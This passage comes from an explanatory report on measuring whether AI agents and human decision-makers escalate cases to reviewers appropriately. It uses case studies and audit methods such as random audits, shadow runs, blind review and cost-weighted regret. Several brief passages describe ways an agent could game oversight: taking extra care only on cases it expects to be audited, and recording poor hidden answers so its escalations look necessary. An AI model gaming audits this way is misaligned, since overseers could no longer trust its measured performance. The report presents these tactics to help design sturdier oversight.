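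This rate resembles precision, if a denial is taken as the sign that a referral was needed. Suppose staff refer 100 requests and the doctors deny 40, a rate of 40%. If staff learn to recognise 30 requests that the doctors would have approved, and approve them directly, the doctors deny 40 of 70, or 57%. Patients get their answers sooner and the doctors save time. But the doctors could also reach 57% by denying 57 of the original 100. A manager who sees only the rate can't tell which happened, which is why the investigators worried that the arrangement would put pressure on doctors.

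It's unclear whether anything changed. CVS's denial rate for post-acute care stayed fairly stable between 2019 and 2022, and the report gives no referral rates from before and after the email.

### Immigration detention

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) took the opposite approach to disagreement and changed its software to agree more with the officers who used it. Since about 2013, officers have used a program called the Risk Classification Assessment when deciding whether to detain someone during deportation proceedings. The program estimates the risk that the person will abscond or endanger the public. It could originally recommend detention or release, or leave the choice to a supervisor, and officers could overrule it.

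Kate Evans and Robert Koulish's *Manipulating Risk* (2020) traces the program's successive versions using records released under freedom of information law. Officers often detained people when the program recommended otherwise, and ICE's revisions made it more likely to recommend detention. In 2018, Reuters reported that ICE had removed the program's option to recommend release the year before.

Changing the tool like this lowers the override rate without changing any decisions. Suppose the program recommends releasing 60 of 100 people and officers override it by detaining 40 of the 60. If ICE rewrites the program to recommend detaining those 40, the overrides fall to zero and the same people are detained. Officers and the software would then agree in every case, but their agreement would no longer be evidence that either was right.

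Revising a tool in response to overrides can be reasonable if somebody checks how the overridden decisions turned out, as the 2011 US banking guidance advised. ICE could have compared how often people absconded or committed offences after officers released them, though it couldn't observe what the detained people would have done if released. The officers' choices alone couldn't show that the program was too lenient.

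ICE's New York office released about 47% of people assessed as low-risk between 2013 and mid-2017, and about 3% over the next two years. These figures come from *Velesaca v. Decker*, a class action in which detainees accused the office of having a "no-release" policy. ICE denied this and said officers judged each case individually. In March 2020 a federal judge found that the detainees were likely to succeed and ordered the office to stop applying the policy.

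The timing is consistent with the removal of the release recommendation being the cause, but the Trump administration was also pressing for more detention in 2017, so officers might have released fewer people whatever the program recommended. ICE isn't known to have had a numerical target for overrides. The errors harmed the people it detained unnecessarily, and the agency's override rate would not have revealed those errors.

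### Disengagements of self-driving cars

In 2014 California began requiring companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to file annual reports of every disengagement. Under the rule, a disengagement occurs when the system detects a failure and hands over control, which corresponds to an escalation, or when the test driver has to take over for safety, which corresponds to an override. The public totals usually combined the two.

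California's Department of Motor Vehicles set no target, but journalists ranked companies by miles per disengagement. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu came first with about 18,000 miles, ahead of Waymo with about 13,000. Baidu's figure came from six disengagements in 108,000 miles. With so few, its true average could plausibly have been anywhere from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles, so the ranking was very unreliable.

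Companies objected to the measure itself. Waymo said in 2020 that the measure gave no relevant insight into what its system could do. Kyle Vogt, a founder of its rival Cruise, called it a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial use. Their objections were self-interested but reasonable, because a company can improve its figure by testing on empty roads or by telling drivers to wait longer before they take over. Waiting longer makes testing more dangerous. The rule also left companies to judge which takeovers were needed for safety.

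Google's first report shows that a company can learn much more by examining each takeover than by counting them. Between September 2014 and November 2015, its test drivers took over for safety reasons 69 times. Google replayed these events in simulation and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 of them. It could not have learned this from the total alone, because a car that would have hit something 60 times could also have had 69 takeovers. The other 56 takeovers weren't necessarily mistakes, because the drivers had to decide before knowing the outcome.

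A high number of miles per disengagement also did not guarantee safety. Cruise reported about 96,000 for 2022, but in October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. The Cruise car had no driver on board, so years of takeovers by test drivers might not represent the conditions it was operating under.

The New York Times reported that Uber was struggling to meet its target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona shortly before one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash mainly to the driver, who was looking at a phone, and criticised Uber for doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages. It did not find that the driver had avoided intervening to help meet the target.

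Newer rules rely more on events that matter in themselves, such as crashes. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. In April 2025 California's DMV proposed replacing its disengagement reports with reports of system failures, and adding data on hard braking and on vehicles that get stuck in traffic. Companies would find it harder to improve these measures by telling drivers not to intervene, though they could still improve them by choosing easier roads.

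### Limits on overriding a credit score

Lenders have managed override rates for decades. A loan officer makes a low-side override by approving an applicant whose credit score is below the lender's cut-off, and a high-side override by refusing one whose score is above it. Many lenders cap low-side overrides because too many of them would defeat the purpose of the score.

A second reason for limiting overrides, unrelated to the model's accuracy, is that discretion allows officers to make exceptions for some kinds of people and not others. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, and a cap reduces the opportunities to do so. But it doesn't make the remaining exceptions fair, and an officer with few to grant might save them for familiar customers.

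A cap on overrides conflicts with the old supervisory advice to treat frequent overrides as a warning that a model is weak. Suppose 3,000 applicants score below a lender's cut-off and the lender allows officers to approve 3% of them, or 90. If the model deteriorates and officers see good reasons to approve 300, the count will still be 90, and a manager will see no change in the rate when a rise should have warned of the problem. The lender could keep the warning by recording the exceptions officers request as well as those they are granted.

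The outcomes of low-side overrides are more informative than their number. If the score predicts that 12% of those 90 borrowers will default and only 6% do, the officers know something the score doesn't capture. Even then, the lender should be careful about raising the cap, because officers who can approve only 90 people will presumably choose the safest, and the next 90 might default more often.

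High-side overrides, in which an officer refuses an applicant with a good score, are harder to check because the lender never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. The lender's accounts show the losses from wrongly approved loans but not the harm to applicants who were wrongly refused. A lender that judges officers by defaults therefore gives them a reason to refuse too many people, and limiting only low-side overrides does not prevent this.

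US regulators' 2026 guidance no longer discusses override rates, so each bank has to set its own limits and decide which outcomes to track.

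## Ways to judge whether an escalation was warranted

The operator of an AI agent can count escalations and see what reviewers did with them. It usually knows much less about the cases the agent handled itself, or about what the agent would have done with the cases it escalated, much as a lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Audits can supply much of the missing information, provided the operator first decides what the auditors should look for.

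### Wrong answers, useful reviews and reasonable escalations

Someone judging an escalation could ask whether the agent's own answer would have been wrong, whether the reviewer improved the outcome, or whether escalating was reasonable given what the agent knew. The answers often differ. The table shows this using the costs from the earlier refund shop example, where a review costs $8 and a wrongly paid refund costs the amount of the claim.

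| Claim and agent's view | What happened | Agent wrong? | Person helped? | Reasonable to escalate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $900 laptop, 90% sure it should pay | The employee pays, and the parcel really was lost | No | No | Yes |
| $900 laptop, 90% sure it should pay | The employee pays, but the customer had the laptop all along | Yes | No | Yes |
| $900 laptop, 90% sure it should pay | The employee refuses a genuine claim | No | Made it worse | Yes |
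| $40 kettle, 95% sure it should pay | The employee spots a photo copied from a website and refuses | Yes | Yes | No |

Under Chow's rule, the agent should escalate the laptop claim and settle the kettle claim itself. The kettle escalation saved $40 only by luck. If the agent escalated 100 such claims, the shop would spend $800 on reviews and save about $200.

An escalation was warranted if it has a "yes" in the last column. Developers can use the other columns to see where the agent was wrong and needs fixing. Managers can use them to see how often reviewers help when deciding whether to train or replace them.

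Doctors in England have an explicit standard of this kind. NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for the National Health Service (NHS), bases most of its recommendations for urgent cancer referral on a 3% risk that the symptoms come from cancer. Its experts chose that figure after considering the expense and clinical downsides of referring more people. Referrals for 100 patients exactly at the threshold are all warranted, even though about 97 of those patients will not have cancer.

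Sometimes an auditor can judge whether an escalation was reasonable without knowing how the case turned out. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) tests a credit-checking system on cases where some data providers don't respond. If the missing data are essential to a compliance decision, the system should escalate, whatever the truth about the applicant. A version that ignored missing responses decided 55.1% of these cases anyway, while one with an extra checking layer decided 6.5%. False alarms and missed warnings both fell, so the improvement didn't come from flagging fewer cases. This approach, like the marking of sufficient evidence in ImpasseBench, works only if somebody can specify in advance what evidence a decision requires.

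### The selective labels problem

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) names the gap in the operator's records and illustrates it with bail. A court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them. The released defendants are a poor guide to the detained ones, because the judge chose whom to release.

The records for each claim contain only one decision, the employee's if the agent escalated the claim and the agent's if it didn't. The operator therefore can't see what the other would have decided. Complaints reveal some of the agent's mistakes, but few customers complain about a refund they shouldn't have received.

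Statisticians often correct for selection by giving more weight to the kinds of case that are under-represented in the data. This can fail if whoever selected the cases knew something that isn't in the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of a judge who sees more than the court's records contain. An agent's own escalations are easier to study in this respect, because an operator can log everything the agent read. Escalations that customers request are harder to study, since customers may know something about their case that they never typed.

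Reweighting also fails if the agent always treats a type of case the same way. If it never escalates password resets, there are no reviewed resets to give more weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling such gaps with the experts' own decisions, assuming that consistency is a sign of correctness. That may be sensible for experienced doctors, but for an agent it would mean assuming that whatever it always does is right, when the operator is trying to find out whether it is.

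### Random audits

In a random audit, the operator samples cases the agent didn't escalate and asks human reviewers whether each should have been escalated. This removes the bias of looking only at escalations and complaints. The operator should draw the sample after the agent has acted, so that the agent can't take extra care with the audited cases.

Many audits skip this step. According to *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on AI-labelled research data, people commonly check only the records that the AI flagged, so they never see the ones it should have flagged but didn't.

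*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) shows how misleading it can be to judge an escalation rule only by the cases it escalates. An AI agent investigated 60 possible frauds, and a rule passed two of them to a person. The agent had been wrong about both, so both escalations were useful. But the agent was also wrong about 19 of the 58 cases it kept, so the rule caught only two of 21 errors, or about 10%. Even the perfect score on the escalated cases probably overstates how well the rule works, because the researchers devised it after seeing where the agent had failed.

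### Shadow runs

An operator can use a shadow run to judge whether an escalation was warranted. When the agent escalates a case, it also records the answer it would have given, and the operator hides that answer from the reviewer. The operator later compares it with the reviewer's decision to see whether the agent would have been wrong.

Shadow runs require few resources, but they work best for single decisions. An agent that stops halfway through repairing a program can't easily record how the rest would have gone. The customer also never sees the hidden answer, so nobody learns whether they would have accepted it. An operator could find out by letting the agent act on a few randomly chosen cases that it would otherwise have escalated, though only where mistakes would do little harm and be easy to reverse.

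### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another person decides the case without seeing the agent's answer or the first reviewer's, so neither can influence the decision. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, measured how large that influence can be. Reviewers checked AI-generated video ads for scenes where the product looked wrong, with or without an AI judge's findings on screen. On the same 60 ads, reviewers who saw the findings marked 58% of scenes as wrong, and two reviewers who didn't see them marked 26% on average. One person reviewed the ads both ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57% with the findings and 19% without.

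Some of this gap may come from reviewers trusting the AI too much. They accepted 75% of its findings about the product, but only 46% of its flags were right on another set of scenes that people had labelled blind. The comparison is rough because the second set probably contained fewer faults.

The blind reviewers weren't necessarily right either. The person who did both reviews marked 25% of scenes in the first third of the blind session and 12% in the last third, while the median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. The same person's marking showed no such decline with the findings on screen. Blind review therefore removes the AI's influence but may also miss faults that the AI would have pointed out. If a blind reviewer and the first reviewer disagree, the operator should ask a third person to review the case rather than assume the blind reviewer is right.

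The influence of AI advice also varies. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court filings, people relied too much on wrong AI recommendations, but the effect was small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

A second AI acting as the reviewer can have the same problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier check could change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge could inspect the evidence itself. Preventing the judge from responding to such claims also removed some helpful corrections, so hiding the earlier verdict is probably better than telling the judge to ignore it.

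### A worked audit

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 cases in a month and escalates 800. Reviewers change its proposed decision in 240 of them. If a changed decision is a fair sign that the case needed a person, the precision of the agent's escalations is 240/800, or 30%.

The operator then draws 460 of the other 9,200 cases at random, and auditors find nine that needed a person. Each audited case represents 20 kept cases, so the agent missed about 180. Recall, the share of cases needing a person that the agent escalated, is:

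240 / (240 + 180) = 57%

Nine is a small number, so the estimate could easily be wrong by chance. The Wilson score method gives a 95% interval of 1.0% to 3.7% for the share of kept cases that needed a person. That means between about 95 and 338 missed cases, and recall between 42% and 72%. NHS England's *Urgent suspected cancer referrals* dashboard uses the same method to calculate margins of error for its percentages.

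If the same audit gave 50% next month, the operator would have little reason to think the agent had got worse. Auditing four times as many cases would roughly halve the width of the interval, to between 49% and 65%, if the share of missed cases stayed the same. But that would take 1,840 reviews, more than twice the number of escalations. *Who Is the Regression About?* recommends a test that gives no verdict when there is too little evidence. The test gave no verdict on a pilot audit of 400 records that found only four misses.

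The interval doesn't allow for the auditors' own mistakes. If they noticed only two thirds of the cases that needed a person, the nine they found would imply about 270 missed cases, and recall would be 47%.

### Rare, severe errors

A random audit is a poor way to find rare, serious errors. Suppose the agent paid a refund into a thief's account in ten of the 9,200 kept cases. An audit of 460 cases has about a 60% chance of missing all ten. Finding none would still be consistent with up to about 60 such errors among the kept cases.

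The operator can improve its chances of finding a severe error by auditing risky cases more often. Say 700 of the kept cases are large claims, and these include eight of the ten severe errors. If the auditors check 350 large claims and 110 of the other 8,500 cases, they still do 460 reviews but have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one severe error.

To estimate totals from this sample, the operator must divide each error by the chance that the auditors would have checked that case. An error in a large claim counts as two, and an error elsewhere counts as about 77. Averaging the audited cases without these weights gives the wrong result. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which the true average is 0.5, but the unweighted average approaches 0.75 as checks on low-scoring cases become rarer.

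Weighted sampling also makes the estimate of recall less reliable, because a single ordinary mistake outside the large claims adds 77 to the estimated number of missed cases, compared with 20 in the random audit. An operator that wants both numbers may need two samples.

*Iterate on an LLM, Serve on an SLM* (2026) combined weighted sampling with blind review to compare a smaller AI system with the larger one in use for deciding which home carers to contact about a job. A professional scheduler reviewed all 77 cases where the systems disagreed and 115 of the 803 where they agreed, without knowing which system had made which decision. After reweighting, the smaller system wrongly rejected fewer carers than the larger one (2.4% against 9.8%) but wrongly approved more (27.3% against 19.9%). The second difference hadn't shown up when the researchers treated the larger system's decisions as the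 correct answers. The review relied on one scheduler's judgement, and another scheduler might have been more lenient.

### Letting the audit set the threshold

Audits can also adjust the agent's escalation threshold while the agent works. The simplest method in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) sends every decision below a confidence threshold to a person and spot-checks a small random share of the rest. The threshold rises sharply when a spot check finds an error, because that error represents many that nobody saw, and falls slightly when a person corrects an error below the threshold. With spot checks on 5% of cases and a limit of 10% on the share of errors that escape review, the rise is 170 times as large as the fall.

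Over time, the share of errors that escape review settles close to the limit, even if the agent's confidence scores are poor. The operator in effect sets a 90% recall target, and the escalation rate can change with the cases. For an operator that insists on a numerical target, recall is a much better choice than a fixed escalation rate.

The guarantee is weak when errors are rare. With a 5% spot-check rate and a typical adjustment setting of 0.05, the expected share of errors that escape could be off by up to 40 divided by the number of errors. That is 10 percentage points after 400 errors and 100 points after 40, which is no guarantee. Gibbs and colleagues also assume that the human reviewer is always right.

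### Why a changed decision is a poor test

The worked audit treated a changed decision as proof that a case needed a person, and some commercial software does the same. Nomotic's *Escalation Analytics Panel*, the documentation for a dashboard, calls an escalation "unnecessary" if the reviewer agrees with the system. It recommends that reviewers change 20–40% of escalated decisions and treats a rate below 10% as a sign of over-escalation.

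The agent in the worked audit, at 30%, would fall in the middle of the recommended range even though it missed about 43% of the cases that needed a person. English family doctors would fail the test. NHS England's *Cancer Waiting Time Statistics* (2025) report 308,636 urgent referrals for July 2025, of which about 6% led to a cancer diagnosis.

Reviewers who defer to the agent will also leave some wrong decisions unchanged, and reviewers sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Suppose blind reviewers re-examine the 800 escalations and find that the agent was wrong in 56 of the 560 cases where the first reviewer agreed with it, and right in 24 of the 240 where the first reviewer changed its answer. The agent was then wrong in 272 cases, so precision is 34%, only slightly above the original 30%, even though the first reviewers got 80 cases wrong. Nomotic warns about reviewers who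 approve nearly everything very quickly, which would catch the most extreme deference but miss more typical cases.

Confirming a decision can also be valuable. An employee who checks the laptop claim and still pays it has reduced the risk of losing $900. The NHS recognises this in its 28-day standard for suspected cancer, which a hospital can meet by diagnosing cancer or by telling the patient it has ruled cancer out.

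### Expert review of drug alerts

Prescribing software alerts a doctor when, for example, a patient may be allergic to a drug, and the doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. Hospitals have been judging these overrides case by case for more than 20 years. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of them. Across these studies, doctors overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts, and experts judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate.

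To judge the overrides, researchers wrote criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines and clinical experience. Pharmacists, doctors or nurses then read the patient's chart and checked the doctor's reason for the override, such as a plan to monitor the patient. They mostly assessed whether the decision was reasonable, and only five of the studies looked at whether patients were harmed.

In one study that Poly and colleagues include, doctors overrode 77% of drug-allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. Experts judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney ones. A hospital that tried to reduce both types of override equally would mostly discourage good decisions about allergies.

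Pairs of experts usually agreed, with scores between 0.79 and 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But across studies, the share of drug-interaction alert overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. That range probably reflects different criteria as well as different patients, so agreement between two people using the same criteria doesn't show that the criteria are right.

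The choice of sample also affects the result. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* judged 68.2% of 496 overrides appropriate, but took them from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so the figure may not apply to their colleagues. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* sampled accepted alerts as well as overridden ones. Many doctors cancelled a prescription after an alert and then ordered it again, so the study counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override. An operator should likewise check whether an agent that drops an action after a person refuses it tries the same action again later.

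### Two-sided limits in trauma care

Ambulance crews decide whether a hospital should have a full trauma team waiting for an injured patient. Undertriage means failing to call a team for someone who needs one, and overtriage means calling one unnecessarily. The American College of Surgeons recommends limits on both, which *Evaluation of Prehospital Undertriage in Relation to Trauma Team Activation* (Düsing, Hagebusch and colleagues, 2024) gives as 5% for undertriage and 50% for overtriage, though other papers cite an overtriage limit of 25–35%. A crew can't meet both limits by calling a team for everyone or for no one. The undertriage limit is much lower because leaving a badly injured patient without a team does more harm than calling one unnecessarily.

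Düsing and colleagues followed 3,754 patients at 12 hospitals in Germany and Switzerland, and a trauma team met 974 of them. The table applies two definitions of needing a team to their figures. One is an injury severity score of at least 16, and the other is a list of criteria chosen to show that a patient needed the team.

| | Severity score of 16 or more | Criteria for needing a team |
| --- | --- | --- |
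| Patients who needed a team | 261 | 764 |
| Share of them who didn't get one | 15.3% | 35.9% |
| Share of all patients without a team who needed one | 1.4% | 9.9% |
| Share of team calls that were unnecessary | 77% | 50% |

The second row is one minus recall and the last row is one minus precision. Changing the definition more than doubles undertriage and cuts overtriage by about a third, even though the decisions and patients are the same. The choice of denominator changes undertriage even more. According to *Trauma team activation and triage of severely injured patients*, the American College of Surgeons divides by all patients who didn't get the highest level of team. By that method and the severity score, these hospitals have 1.4% undertriage, well within the 5% limit. Dividing by the patients who needed a team puts them over the limit, at 15.3%.

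The severely injured patients without a team died less often than those with one, 5% against 10%. Crews had called the team for the patients who looked worst, so this difference doesn't show that the team was useless. For the same reason, if escalated cases turned out worse than cases the agent handled itself, that wouldn't show that the operator's reviewers do harm.

In *Trauma undertriage at a University Hospital in North Norway*, 63% of the severely injured patients who didn't get a trauma team had met at least one of the national criteria for calling one. Those missed calls were avoidable with the information available at the time, but catching the rest would require better criteria.

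A hospital can also report low undertriage because it hasn't looked for missed patients. *The Norwegian national trauma registry* found an undertriage rate of 24% in 2023. Its comparison of hospitals includes only those that had searched for such patients systematically, so hospitals can't rank well simply by not looking.

### Urgent cancer referrals in England

England publishes two measures of how well family doctors choose patients for urgent cancer referral. The conversion rate, or precision, is the share of referred patients who turn out to have cancer. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of treated cancer patients who came through an urgent referral. The health service can measure recall without an audit because most missed cancers eventually appear in its records, whereas a wrongly refused refund may never appear in a shop's records.

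| Year ending March | Referrals per 100,000 people | Conversion rate | Detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 1,730 | 10.8% | 42.3% |
| 2023 | 5,071 | 6.0% | 55.6% |

These NHS England figures show that doctors referred almost three times as many people and caught a larger share of cancers, while the conversion rate, the share of referrals that led to a cancer diagnosis, fell. NICE had deliberately lowered its referral threshold from 5% to 3% in 2015, according to *Trends and variation in urgent referrals for suspected cancer 2009/2010–2019/2020*, but a manager who watched only the conversion rate would conclude that the doctors' judgement had deteriorated.

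A better test is whether the additional referrals were worthwhile. Referrals led to about 187 cancer diagnoses per 100,000 people in 2010 and about 304 in 2023. The 3,341 extra referrals therefore found about 117 more cancers, or 3.5%, just above the 3% threshold. This calculation is rough because the population also aged. An operator whose agent starts escalating more often could make the same calculation for the added escalations, whose precision will usually be lower than the average.

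More referrals don't always mean better detection. For lung cancer, referrals rose from 85 to 145 per 100,000 people, but the share of referrals that led to a cancer diagnosis (the conversion rate) fell from 26.4% to 12.7%, and the share of cancers found through these referrals (the detection rate) fell from 36.4% to 28.0%.

*Use of the English urgent referral pathway for suspected cancer and mortality* (Møller, Gildea and colleagues, 2015) compared these measures with deaths among 215,284 cancer patients. Compared with patients at average practices, those at practices with high detection rates were about 4% less likely to die at any given time, and those at practices with low rates were about 4% more likely to. The conversion rate had no association with mortality, so a target for it would have rewarded doctors for something that didn't help their patients live longer.

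The study can't prove that referring more people saves lives, because practices that refer more may also provide better care in other ways. Earlier diagnosis also lengthens measured survival after diagnosis, even if the patient dies no later than they otherwise would have.

### Cost-weighted regret

Raising precision usually lowers recall, and vice versa. Neither measure includes the cost of mistakes, and nor does ASK-F1. Cost-weighted regret uses the two costs that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave their models: the cost of a wrong action and the labour cost of an escalation. Regret on a case is the cost of the agent's choice minus the cost of the best choice.

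Suppose again that a wrong action costs 10 and an escalation costs 2. A needless escalation has a regret of 2, and a missed one has a regret of 10 − 2, or 8. In the worked audit, the agent's total is:

560 × 2 + 180 × 8 = 2,560

Suppose another agent handles the same cases and escalates 400, of which 200 warranted escalation. It fails to escalate 220 others that also warranted it. Its regret is 2,160, which makes it the better agent at these costs. If a wrong action cost 50, its regret would be 10,960, compared with 9,760 for the first agent. The first agent becomes better once a wrong action costs more than 20. A risk-coverage curve shows the same trade-off, but the operator needs the costs to choose a point on it.

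The audit's estimate of missed cases ranges from 95 to 338, so the first agent's regret could be anywhere from about 1,900 to 3,800. The operator should therefore compare both agents on the same audited cases, because much of the chance variation then cancels out.

This version of regret relies on hindsight, so it penalises the agent for escalating a laptop claim that turned out to be genuine. That is unfair when judging a single case, but it doesn't distort a comparison between agents on the same cases, because the cost of the best choices is the same for all of them. The agent with the lowest regret therefore also has the lowest total cost. To judge a single escalation, the operator should replace the outcome with a probability, preferably one based on how often the agent has been right in similar audited cases. If that is 70%, acting has an expected cost of 3 and escalating costs 2, so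 an agent that acts has a regret of 1, however the case turns out.

### Measures that are harder to game

Each measure has weaknesses, but an operator can make gaming harder by tracking several that catch different tricks. For example, an agent that escalates everything will miss no cases but have very low precision, while one that escalates only obvious errors will have high precision but miss many cases.

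| Measure | How someone could still game it |
| --- | --- |
| Missed cases, from a random audit | Define "needed a person" narrowly, or leave abandoned conversations out of the sample |
| Precision, from shadow runs and blind review | Have the agent record poor hidden answers, so that its escalations look necessary |
| Severe errors, from a weighted sample | Label risky cases as routine so that auditors seldom check them |
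| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Plant easy errors, or tell reviewers what to look for |
| Customers who return with the same problem, through any channel | Make it harder to get in touch |
| Cost-weighted regret | Put a low price on harm to customers |

Most of these tricks require control over the definitions, the sample or the costs. The operator should therefore give those choices to someone whose pay doesn't depend on the results, and that person should make them before anyone sees the figures. The escalation rate is still worth recording alongside these measures because the operator needs it to plan staffing.

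All of these measures could still miss a harm that is tiny in each case. If an agent underpays 5,000 customers by $2 each, an auditor reading one claim at a time could reasonably decide that no claim needed a person, even though customers have lost $10,000 in total. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* finds that current rules for reporting AI incidents have this weakness because they assess incidents one at a time and miss harm that accumulates. It proposes monitoring ongoing harms against a tolerance, as financial services do. For the refund agent, that could mean adding up small underpayments and alerting a person when the total passes a limit. A supplier could still stay below the limit by splitting the same error across several categories.
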